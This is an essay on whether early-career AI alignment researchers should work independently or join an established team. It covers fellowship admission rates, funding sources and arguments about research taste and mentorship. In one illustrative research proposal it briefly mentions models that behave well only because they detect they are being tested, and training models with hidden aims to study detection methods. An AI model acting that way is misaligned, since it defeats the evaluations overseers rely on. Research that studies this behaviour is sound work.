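# Independent alignment research or an established team: the choice for early-career researchers

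## The choice and the options between its two ends

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or analyse a model to find out, for example, whether it deceives the people overseeing it or which internal features drive a given answer. Other work is mathematical or philosophical and concerns what an agent is and what it would take for one to share human aims. Junior researchers do the same kind of work on a smaller scale. They read, reproduce published results, code and run experiments, and write up their findings. On a team, someone more senior usually picks the question and criticises the draft.

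Newcomers to alignment research can work alone on a question of their own, or they can first join an established team, meaning a research group at a company, nonprofit, government institute or university where experienced researchers supervise juniors. Advocates of solo work value originality and ownership of the problem, while those who favor joining a team warn that working alone risks low output and lost years. Both camps use "independent" loosely, and most options fall between working entirely alone and joining an established team.

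### What "independent" means

John Wentworth, who works on alignment and the theory of agency outside any institution, distinguished two senses of "independent" in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). In the narrow sense, it means being self-employed, with no boss and no guaranteed income. In the broad sense, it means not following anyone else's research agenda. An agenda is a chosen set of questions with a reason why answering them would help. Someone on a personal grant who takes direction from an established researcher is self-employed but, in Wentworth's view, not independent in the broad sense. A doctoral student with a permissive supervisor may be free to choose a problem despite having an employer of sorts. Below, "independent research" means work that meets both criteria, done outside any employer or degree programme on an agenda the researcher sets.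 Wentworth recommends it partly because he considers alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that the field has no agreed framing of its problems or methods.

A year later, Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in machine learning and later the head of the alignment organisation Apollo Research, instead distinguished independent research from upskilling by the aim of the work. In *Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022), independent research is meant to add to existing knowledge, while upskilling is meant to make the person better and need not produce anything new. He reports that people who ask him about independent research often realise during the conversation that they would rather understand and replicate existing work.

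Whether a solo year was wasted depends partly on whether its purpose was research or training. Six months spent reproducing other people's papers is a poor return on a research grant but may be an excellent return on a training grant.

### Seven arrangements, from solo to supervised

The table runs from least supervision to most. Two of its rows are programmes. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote, with small teams working under a mentor, an experienced researcher who regularly reviews a junior's choices and results. MATS is a full-time, fixed-term fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs juniors with mentors. The entries for PhDs and junior posts describe common practice, which varies a lot between supervisors and employers.

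| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who gives feedback, and how often | Who pays | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, on savings | The researcher | Nobody by default; forum readers, or people the researcher contacts | The researcher | Until the savings run out |
| Solo, on a grant | The researcher, in a plan that a funder accepts | As above; some funders add progress check-ins | A grantmaker | Often three to twelve months |
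| Side project beside a job or degree | The researcher | Irregular; a colleague or supervisor who takes an interest | The employer or university, for the main work | Open; often under a year |
| Part-time team programme (SPAR) | The mentor, who proposes a project | The mentor, who gives 2–10 hours a week to supervision | Mentees support themselves; projects can apply for expenses | Three months at 5–20 hours a week, sometimes longer |
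| Full-time fellowship (MATS) | Mentor and fellow, within the mentor's area | The mentor, typically weekly, plus a research manager | MATS: stipend, housing, meals and computing | About 10–12 weeks, then a possible 6–12 months |
| PhD | Student and supervisor, within the supervisor's field | The supervisor, weekly to monthly | University, research council or outside funder | Three to six years |
| Junior post | The employer or team lead | Team lead and colleagues, weekly or daily | The employer | A fixed contract or open-ended |

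The options differ more in feedback than in money. Solo researchers can get feedback, but only if they seek it out. Wentworth notes that experienced researchers ignore most forum posts that don't look promising to them, and that a direct message asking for feedback works much better. A novice mainly needs these researchers for their research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are promising before the results are in.

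Independent researchers often live on savings before they receive a grant. Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and received his first grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field would need only a few months. He also says that he already had substantial relevant background, so a recent graduate should probably budget for more time.

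According to SPAR's page for mentors, the mentor chooses the research question, writes the proposal and decides whom to accept, and can reject every applicant. Mentees submit regular written reports, and a project can apply for up to $30,000 to cover expenses such as computing. Mentors must be roughly at the level of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow, so they may be only a few years ahead of the people they supervise, though this is still much more support than having no supervisor.

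MATS supervises fellows closely at first, then gives them more independence. For the cohort that runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, it offers $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. According to MATS's description of the programme, about three quarters continue, and by then it expects them to pursue their research with high autonomy. The extension accounts for around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. A fellow who completes both phases gets about three months of close supervision, then does something closer to grant-funded solo work, with colleagues nearby.

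### How scarce supervised places are

The newest detailed admission figures for MATS come from *MATS fellow selection* (May 2026), which analyses application data from five cohorts to help redesign the programme's admissions. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics, and roughly 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, equal to 5.5% of all applicants and 20% of those who reached the mentors.

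The analysis is on a general hosting service, not MATS's own domain, so its numbers deserve some caution. MATS's home page gives no admission rate for comparison, but it lists 631 participants to date, up from 446 in the call for the summer 2026 cohort. That increase of 185 is consistent with a cohort of about 120, though this is a weak check.

The scoring formula is informative about who gets through. For experimental work, the MATS analysis gives the composite score as

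0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Before the three parts are added together, the research score is multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant has direct experience in the mentors' topics, 0.85 if the experience is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. With equal marks on all three parts, an applicant whose research experience is in a distant field ends up 20% below one with experience in alignment. Half of the score for entry to a research training programme therefore depends on research skill that the applicant already has, so newcomers have to acquire it somewhere else first.

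SPAR is easier to enter, and it publishes its own figures. According to its *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in the autumn 2025 round got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The 20% acceptance rate quoted on forums is correct only for the middle group. One applicant, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), puts the overall rate for their cohort at around 18%, which is consistent with SPAR's figures.

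These percentages suggest that each extra application helps less than the first. If we take the midpoint of each band and treat applications as independent, the chance of success per application is about 9% for people who sent one or two and about 5% for people who sent six to ten, presumably because applicants start with the projects that suit them best. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

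SPAR has also been growing, from more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, when it expected to take over 200 mentees, to more than 130 projects in spring 2026. MATS has moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity. Other fellowships are at least as selective as MATS. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates that Pivotal's own research fellowship accepts 3.5% of applicants and says that many AI safety programmes accept between 1% and 5%.

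At the rates above, someone who applies to MATS, Pivotal and a handful of SPAR projects would have about a 73% chance of being rejected by all three programs if their decisions were independent. The share of such applicants who end up with nothing is probably higher, because the same strong candidates tend to get several offers. Applying also takes time. The applicant who recorded SPAR's rate spent 22 hours on the MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors, and did not get an offer.

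Admission rates suggest that few newcomers have two offers to choose between, though debates about solo and team work often assume they do. After a round of rejections, many must choose between working alone for a while and leaving the field, perhaps with a side project as a compromise and another application the next year. Hobbhahn listed the shortage of positions among his reasons for working independently and hoped it was temporary, but it persists four years later, despite several expansions. Geography narrows the choice further. Steven Byrnes, commenting under Hobbhahn's post, said he became an independent researcher because he didn't want to move city and few if any of the organisations that might have hired him took remote workers.

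Nobody has counted how many rejected applicants leave the field. Someone who takes an ordinary software job after three rejections appears in no alumni survey or grant record. Because these people are not visible, it is easy to judge a path by those who succeeded on it. This survivorship bias distorts the picture of both independent research and established teams.

### Who pays individuals in late 2026

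When Wentworth wrote his guide, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the one obvious place to send readers for funding. It paid many individuals to do alignment research or prepare for it. His own applications took about a day to write, and he heard back in about a month. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average.

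The LTFF is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing managers explain that other funders have entered the field and that they have other work they consider more valuable. They also mention legal friction, since unusual grants, including those to individuals, took disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together and individuals can apply. The first round is expected to pay out $15–25 million, with further rounds roughly every three months.

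The direct successor is the Transformative AI Fund. It accepts applications at any time, and typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Individuals remain eligible, but the emphasis has shifted to new organisations, which EA Funds hopes to help start. In its launch post, EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of ways to develop people but too few organisations to employ them. The fund began with about $1 million, and EA Funds warns that replies will be slow in the first months.

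For a newcomer, the likelier source is now BlueDot Impact, which also runs introductory courses in AI safety. It has two schemes for individuals:

- BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* pay up to $20,000 for time, living costs or computing. The form takes about 15 minutes, a decision arrives in about five days, and the only routine duty afterwards is a short report. BlueDot has made 1,362 of these grants for $4.3 million, so the average is only about $3,200. People already connected with its courses or active in the field stand a better chance.
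- BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000 and take about two weeks to decide. The 84 awards so far average about $63,000. The recipient must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates and attend regular check-ins, and must return what is left on finding a full-time job. BlueDot generally won't fund a master's degree or a PhD.

Neither scheme can send money to India or China, among some two dozen countries, which rules out a large number of potential applicants.

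Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, covers some of those gaps. Its *Career development and transition funding* is open to applicants in any country and pays for graduate study as well as independent study. The funder aims to answer within six weeks. It looks for cases where its money would make a difference, and it may turn down people who could get equivalent support elsewhere. One of its example applicants is a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some interpretability projects, which study how a network arrives at its outputs. In Hobbhahn's terms, this is mostly upskilling.

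Most of this money is for getting into the field. BlueDot lists "a sustained independent contribution" among the things a transition grant can lead to, and the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons could both fund a lone researcher with an agenda. But beginners who want to be paid for open-ended work on their own question will have to persuade a funder whose programme is mainly for something else. Six months of learning is easier to justify, and if BlueDot pays for it, the grant comes with weekly check-ins.

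## The argument for working independently

Many newcomers work alone because no team has made them an offer. Wentworth argues that some people should work alone even if they have a choice. His argument in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment lacks the right framing of its problems. Researchers are missing answers, and they also disagree about which questions to ask.
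2. New framings come from people who are not committed to the agendas of senior researchers and existing organisations.
3. Independent researchers are such people, because nobody hands them an agenda.
4. So the field needs more independent researchers.

Wentworth wrote mainly for people who already have the technical skills. He thought this probably meant graduate-level education, though not necessarily a PhD. He knew a few people who thought less than a full undergraduate degree could be enough. He also thought the field had recruited too heavily among undergraduates and had room for older people with more knowledge. Someone who starts working independently straight after a first degree is therefore relying on an argument that Wentworth made mostly for other people.

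### Is alignment still preparadigmatic?

The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In his account, a new field starts without agreement on theories or facts and eventually settles on a dominant approach, or paradigm. Researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles until they find too many results it can't explain. This leads to a crisis, which ends when a better approach wins. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to build the subject from its foundations and could choose experiments freely because there was no standard set of phenomena to explain. Wentworth thought alignment was in a similar state in 2021, partly because it concerned technology that nobody had invented yet.

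Researchers now have capable language models to experiment on, and they agree on some measurements. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short personal overview, says that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with the behaviour their developers specify, but that this improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more optimistic about the framing, though not necessarily about the schedule. It argues that some older worries do not apply to language models and guesses that the work is 10–20% done, an estimate that requires some idea of what the whole job involves.

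The best-documented case is mechanistic interpretability. Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that this subfield has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate a unit, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in 1959. They also disable parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do with brains. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compiled a common list of problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Such a list would be hard to write without much shared framing.

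However, Sharkey also thinks that the subfield entered a crisis around 2025. Its main method, sparse dictionary learning, breaks a network's internal activity into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Features still have no satisfactory definition, larger dictionaries split them into smaller ones, and attempts to use them for practical tasks have had mixed results. This partly restores support for Wentworth's first premise, which only requires that the current frames are inadequate. It helps his second premise less, because people well inside a research programme can evidently question its foundations too. Sharkey tentatively proposes replacing the method with parameter decomposition, which breaks up the network's weights instead of its activity and comes from work by his own team and others.

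The first premise applies best where experiments can't settle the question. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes work that people can evaluate through experimental feedback or formal methods from what it calls conceptual alignment research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has spent about a decade on the conceptual side, says in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. In his view, the field has barely addressed basic questions such as what values are. In the comments, he compares the task to reaching the moon from ancient Greece. In this comparison, most leading alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. The mathematical theory of agents is like mathematicians playing around, which leads to calculus, but only after a very long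 time.

In 2026, "preparadigmatic" describes conceptual alignment work fairly well, but only some experimental work. A newcomer who plans to run existing interpretability tools on an open model can't use the lack of a paradigm to justify working without a supervisor.

Wentworth advises newcomers to a preparadigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and strategy. But Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that practitioners already recognise as acute. If he is right, a newcomer with a new frame should find out which problems people in rival schools care about and then solve one of them. That takes close contact with those schools, which is harder to get when working alone.

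### Where new framings come from

Being uncommitted to an agenda does not make someone original. Wentworth himself quotes a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who try to take a new direction end up taking the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried too. Novices are especially prone to this because they don't know what others have tried.

Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He calls this using your "Pareto frontier", a combination of skills in which nobody else beats you, even if many people beat you at each skill separately. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory for his work on agency, and he lists category theory, evolutionary biology and user interface design as other sources. He warns that an idea built only from programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone in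 alignment reads may well have been done already. A better sign is that an existing strategy looks obviously wrong to you for reasons that a typical reader of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, would not see.

The history of interpretability offers some support. According to Sharkey, when interpretability researchers took up sparse dictionary learning around 2022, it was already well known in computational neuroscience, with papers going back to 1996. This is a single example, and Sharkey wants to show that interpretability descends from neuroscience, but it suggests that a useful "new" frame may be an old one from a neighboring field.

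For people without such knowledge, rarity is a poor guide to what to study, as a commenter under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* pointed out. Fewer alignment researchers know geology than economics, but economics is probably still more useful for a theory of agents. The reply suggested an exercise in which people propose alignment strategies, look for ways they fail, and then study whatever seems useful. People who do this should end up different enough from each other, but someone who studies only machine learning should diversify. A PhD may not help much here either. Another commenter, in the seventh year of one, noted that doctoral programmes give students a moderately broad background at first and then make them specialise more every year.

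The second premise is more plausible as the claim that new framings come from people who know something the field doesn't and are free to use it. Working alone provides only the freedom. A physicist or biologist with ten years of experience also has the knowledge, while a recent computer science graduate usually knows only what everyone else in the field knows. Whether small groups produce more original science than large ones is a separate empirical question.

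### How free independent researchers are

The third premise is true in that no manager assigns the work. But Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice* warns that newcomers already defer to others on many important questions without noticing, and that people can spend years on research built on an assumption they never examined. He also describes a trap he calls the "Outside the Box" box, in which people ask "alignment to what?" because that is the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid learning what others in the field have found.

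Independent researchers also need money and readers. Wentworth reports that in 2021 one LTFF manager looked for an application that clearly showed an understanding of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. All three depended on the judgement of people already in the field. A 50-year-old independent researcher, commenting under Wentworth's guide, agreed that some alignment work suits solo researchers but warned that the forum might be a place for people who prefer particular problems and styles, in which case a good new idea could attract little interest. A solo researcher who depends on grants and forum feedback will be tempted to shift towards the kind of work its readers already like.

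Another commenter there recommended academia or industry, partly for the financial stability. People working alone may take longer to do good research, because intuitions take time to develop and a supervisor makes everything easier. They also find it harder to tell whether they are making progress, whereas a paper that is accepted at a good conference and cited by others is some evidence of quality. Wentworth's defenders can reply that conference reviewers judge new frames poorly because they rely on the old ones. That is a fair reply for an experienced researcher with a real alternative, but it leaves a novice without even the ordinary check on bad work. The commenter also suggested a compromise that deserves more attention than it gets: finding a good supervisor outside AI safety who has useful methods and is happy for the student to work on safety.

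Evidence about people who followed the guide's advice would be more useful than further argument. A later reviewer said they would ideally hear from someone who had started independent research because of the guide, or from grantmakers and senior researchers who had seen people do so.

### The Hamming questions

Freedom to choose a problem is of little use to someone who chooses badly. Wentworth's answer is an exercise named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Hamming used to join the chemists at lunch and ask them what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. He had to find somewhere else to eat after he eventually asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important.

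Wentworth similarly asks newcomers what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. He thinks newcomers' most common mistake is to have no model of the field's main bottlenecks. "I want to work on interpretability because it seems important" is a poor answer. A better one, invented for illustration, would be: "We can't tell from tests whether a model behaves well only because it detects the test, so I will train small models with a known hidden aim and see which methods find it." It names an obstacle, proposes a step and could turn out to be wrong.

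In 2021 Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers got funding. He called such answers roughly sufficient and said there were other ways in. Byrnes, for instance, said he began by aiming for minor contributions, such as helpful comments on other people's posts.

An applicant can answer Hamming's questions well enough to get funding and still be wrong about the problem. Wentworth told a commenter that he and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications, had very different views on what matters most. He said they would probably rank applications very differently but would mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. To meet that cutoff, research only had to be valuable under some plausible model. Hamming's questions also don't require anyone to work alone. He put them to salaried chemists at a large industrial laboratory, and a newcomer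 can ask them of a team before joining it.

### Ownership as training in judgement

Some people value solo work for its effect on the researcher, however the research turns out. When you own a project, you choose the question, decide when to give up and live with the results. Commenting on Hobbhahn's advice, a researcher who posts as Jozdien wrote that he gained a lot from trying to do something entirely original when he first took alignment seriously, though he agreed with Hobbhahn that upskilling is sometimes the better path.

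A junior researcher who only carries out a mentor's plan gets less practice at making research decisions. But practice improves judgement only if people find out which of their decisions were bad, and in conceptual work that can take years. Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice* offers a partial substitute for a mentor, the Builder/Breaker game. The player proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He tells beginners to break about five proposals, do other things for a while, then come up with one or two more and break those, along with some from the literature. He recommends doing this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He prefers complete designs because people who work only on components don't learn to notice when a proposal has only moved the difficulty somewhere else.

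Players get feedback faster from the game than from the field, but they have to spot the flaws themselves, and a beginner will miss some. Benson-Tilsen still sees a role for mentors. He says their advice should be firm but abstract, so that the junior researcher has room to find new ways of thinking.

*Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends that beginners treat early independent work mainly as upskilling, by replicating existing machine learning papers and then adding small modifications. They can check their work against the published results. For experimental research, this seems a better way to start than attempting an original contribution, and beginners still decide what to replicate and what to change.

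### Problems that are hard to explain

Another argument for independence is that teams don't offer jobs working on the most important problems. It draws on a distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

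Wei Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but may well deploy one with problems they can't see. Solving a visible, or "legible", problem therefore removes a reason to wait while the illegible ones remain. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. His list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes many philosophical problems, as well as the difficulty of winning an AI race under safety constraints and the likelihood that attack will be easier than defence.

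Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important technical problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them can expect less funding and mentorship, and fewer research positions and collaborators. If he is right, researchers who join a team first may end up working on other problems.

Confused ideas are also hard to explain, so a funder who rejects an illegible proposal may be overlooking a deep problem or correctly turning down a muddle, and the applicant can't tell which from the rejection. Benson-Tilsen says that he gives his advice without justification and has mentored people with unknown success. He doesn't especially think his readers should attempt the problem, since he considers it more important to stop research on AGI capabilities. He advises those who do attempt it to keep a way out, and says they can do some more legible work alongside.

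Wei Dai's distinction does not settle whether to work alone either. One response to an illegible problem is to make it legible, and an organisation with an audience can do that better than an unknown individual. Benson-Tilsen thinks good work on making problems legible is arguably more valuable at the margin than alignment research itself, because it helps slow capabilities research.

### Objections to joining frontier companies

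Some people who worry about AI risk tell every engineer who seeks their advice not to work at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that these companies use safety work for purposes the researchers did not intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. Developers can use tests of dangerous capabilities as targets for improving performance. Interpretability research could lead to more efficient models. Even research with no commercial use can give a company an excuse to continue scaling.

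The critics also think that commercial pressure at these companies distorts employees' judgement about which research directions are sensible. They say that Richard Ngo, a former research scientist at OpenAI, noticed this first-hand. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent people from taking important insights with them when they leave. The critics say that the companies offer few chances for direct mentorship, and that anyone good enough to get hired could already do high-quality research elsewhere.

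People who defend joining a company point to its models, computing power and colleagues. The critics concede that companies have produced landmark alignment papers and a large share of the world's interpretability research. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as the models improve. The value of joining a company therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is. If that kind of iteration will solve most of the remaining problems, researchers with access to successive models have a large advantage. If the critics are right that it won't, the access is worth much less and the harm from faster progress matters more.

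Even if the critics are right about the frontier companies, their objections give a newcomer no reason to turn down a nonprofit or a university group. The critics themselves recommend policy organisations and technical groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, all of which are teams.

### Why the field and the individual can disagree

Even if Wentworth is right that the field would benefit from more independent researchers, it doesn't follow that any particular newcomer should become one. The invented numbers below illustrate why.

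| Path | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Average value | Chance of producing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Solo | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 96% |

The field benefits from the sum of everyone's work. If 100 people join teams, the expected total value is about 60. If they work alone, it is about 80, nearly all of it from four people. Working alone is therefore better for the field, but each individual is 15 times as likely to produce something of value on a team. Someone who needs a publication, a reference or a salary next year can reasonably choose the team even if they care a great deal about the field.

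Solo work's advantage to the field also depends on a small difference in the chance of success. If *p* is the chance that a solo researcher succeeds, the two averages are equal when 20 × *p* = 0.6, or *p* = 3%. Below that, the field is better off with team members as well, and nobody can tell whether a newcomer's chance is 2% or 4%. Even with 100 solo researchers who each have a 4% chance, there is about a 23% chance that two or fewer succeed, for a total of 40 or less. The calculation also assumes that the successes are all different. If Shimi is right that people who seek untried directions converge on the obvious one, several of them may find the same thing, and the field gains its value only once.

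This sort of bet is safer for a funder with many grants than for a grantee with only one career. In a comment under his guide, Wentworth said there was then enough money to fund projects based on views he thought were probably wrong but plausible. Another commenter worried that people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher might give up too much for it, especially if they lack a financial safety net. In the invented example, a grant that covers living costs, along with some help finding a job afterwards, would narrow the gap between what is good for the field and for the researcher.

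### A trial of 12 to 16 weeks

Newcomers can test themselves before they commit. One commenter under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* had just quit a job, had a bachelor's degree in AI and could live for about three years without an income. They proposed to spend eight weeks trying to solve AI safety, write up the results and apply for a grant. Wentworth replied that eight weeks would probably be enough to write up their background models and strategy and see whether grantmakers wanted to fund them. He suggested 12 to 16 weeks to find out whether they would have large insights or make significant progress, since his own insights usually take about three months. He also thought that writing up the process was more important than writing up the results, because it makes a funder less likely to wrongly reject the application.

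Another commenter suggested a quicker check, in which you skim several research agendas and the first pages of some papers, then decide which approach looks most promising and where you could contribute most. If the approaches all look the same to you, you are probably not suited to independent research, which requires you to rely on your own judgement every day.

A trial can show whether someone works steadily without a boss, can explain a plan to strangers and still likes the problem after three months. It is a weaker test of talent. If a researcher as productive as Wentworth had insights at random, on average once every 13 weeks, they would have none in about 40% of 12-week trials and 29% of 16-week trials. A trial would have to last about 30 weeks to bring the chance of seeing no insights below 10%.

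Even an unreliable trial can change the decision. Suppose the chance of solo success is 4%, as in the invented example above, and a trial looks promising for two thirds of the people who would eventually succeed and one tenth of those who wouldn't. A promising trial then raises the chance of success to about 22%, and a disappointing one lowers it to about 1.5%. Since 1.5% is below the 3% threshold, both the field and the individual should then prefer a team. This only works if someone experienced judges the trial, so the newcomer has to ask for feedback before the money runs out. Those who do well still have about a 78% chance of producing nothing if they continue alone, but they have a piece of work to show a mentor.

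## The argument for joining a team first

A newcomer learns little from a trial of solo work unless someone experienced judges the result. People who favour joining a team first think beginners need that judgement every week, starting while they are still deciding what to work on. Their argument is more about how people learn research than about how much a team gets done.

### Who should work alone?

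Hobbhahn begins with the apparent paradox that independent research looks like the wrong choice whether or not someone is ready for it. It requires an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline and some way of noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who have all of these, while people who don't have them yet will probably do weak or inefficient research alone, unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

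He doesn't accept that conclusion, and lists five situations in which independent research makes sense:

- It is a side project or a transition. A master's or PhD student who already has some research skills can spend less than a year on a safety question that their main work doesn't cover. He considers this the most obvious case.
- No existing group works on the researcher's agenda, but a funder finds it convincing. His example is Wentworth. He thinks such people should eventually become mentors, because an agenda that is new and good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.
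- The researcher doesn't want a full-time job, perhaps because of family.
- Existing institutions have too few positions.
- The researcher wants to stay independent for some other reason, such as location or complete freedom.

Only the second situation gives a reason to expect better research from working alone. In the others, working alone suits the life someone wants, is their only option, or comes after they have learned to do research elsewhere. None of these situations applies to a newcomer who has an offer from a team, wants a full-time job and has no unusual research agenda.

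The paradox is weaker for people without an offer. An institution may lack the budget for someone it would otherwise hire. Even at MATS, most applicants whom mentors rank get no offer, however good they are. A rejection therefore doesn't show that someone would do poor research alone, though they will have to do it without the help successful applicants get.

### How a solo grant tends to go

Hobbhahn also guesses at how a solo grant goes by default. Someone excited about alignment sends a proposal to a funder, who has general knowledge of the field and finds the proposal plausible. The project starts well, then runs into roadblocks that turn out to be larger than they first seemed. The researcher narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious and picks out one small subquestion. By the time this work makes progress, the grant has almost run out, so the researcher publishes an unfinished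 write-up. Readers respond kindly to the effort and the preliminary findings, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

He doesn't say how many grants he based this guess on. Much of what he describes could also happen to a supervised beginner, though a supervisor would probably step in sooner. Funders mainly ask whether a plan would be valuable if it worked. A mentor can also point out before the start that the plan is far too big for six months, and can press the junior to drop it at the first serious roadblock. Solo researchers have to make that decision themselves. Hobbhahn suggests they ask how likely further work is to change their final verdict on the project, and stop if the answer is "not very".

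His other remedies also require the researcher to take the initiative. Before starting, they should write two or three pages on the goal, the steps and the related work, and ask someone more senior whether the project is worthwhile and small enough for one person. They should look for collaborators and commit to publishing the result, even if nothing worked. A solo grant doesn't end with a certificate, so they have to produce their own evidence of skill. He thinks joining a programme is almost surely better than working alone if its interests overlap with the researcher's, and that people should apply even if their chances are low.

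Hobbhahn worries that independent research will become the standard answer whenever institutions are full, and that bad experiences will drive people out of the field. Jozdien described a similar experience in a comment on Hobbhahn's post. He said he gained a lot from attempting original work early, but he lacked the context to know what was new or which parts would be difficult. Because he had expected to contribute something original so soon, he became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

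### Why research taste develops slowly

Research involves many skills, and people learn each of them about as fast as they find out that they were wrong.

| Typical time before a mistake shows | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
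| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; recognising a bad idea without first doing the project |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Research taste falls mostly in the last two rows of the table. In a year of full-time work, a beginner may correct hundreds of mistakes in their code, but if each project takes four to six months, they find out only two or three times whether they chose a good problem.

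Small differences in taste can matter a lot, because a project requires many decisions in a row. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with several researchers, gives the example of a four-step proof. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step completes the proof in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴). Someone who picks it 60% of the time succeeds in only 13%, less than a third as often.

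The same post argues that taste grows with experience because experienced researchers have seen more ideas succeed and fail. A beginner can see more of them by running experiments, which gives the most reliable answers but is slow and can be expensive. Reading papers is quicker, but published papers mostly report ideas that worked, and readers can easily believe they would have predicted the result. To guard against this hindsight, a beginner can read only a paper's motivation, write down the experiment they would run, and compare it with what the researchers did.

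The third way is to ask someone more experienced. A large machine learning experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour. *A model of research skill* calls this a speedup of about 7,000 times, which counts every hour of the ten months that ten experiments would take, including nights and weekends. Counting only working hours, the speedup is still about 1,700 times. But these figures measure only how quickly the answers come, and the post concedes that a mentor's opinion is less reliable than the result of an experiment.

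Mentors also help with the skills that are slow to learn. They can suggest a first problem, so that a junior researcher can practise running experiments before learning to choose questions. They know which earlier papers are relevant and can spot when a result doesn't support the claim based on it.

### Conviction comes before judgement

Novices often become convinced that a direction is promising well before they can recognise a bad one. Some conviction is useful because it keeps people going when experiments fail. Pursuing an idea that seems certain to work and watching it fail is also instructive if it takes a few days, but a solo researcher with a grant can spend six months learning the same lesson.

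Some experienced researchers tell beginners to spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and to extend an existing paper instead of looking for the best possible idea. Beginners can do much of this alone, because they learn from bugs and failed replications with or without a mentor. The argument for joining a team is therefore weakest in the first month or two and becomes stronger when they have to choose a longer project.

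Researchers disagree about how soon to give up on a project. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each one unless the current project looks truly promising. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, an independent researcher who recently had a first safety paper accepted at a workshop recommends committing to one problem. The researcher used to move on whenever a project got difficult, and thinks this prevented substantive contributions.

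Both pieces of advice may be right for different people. Some beginners give up too early and others too late, and it is hard to tell which mistake you are making. A mentor who has watched several people get stuck can judge this better.

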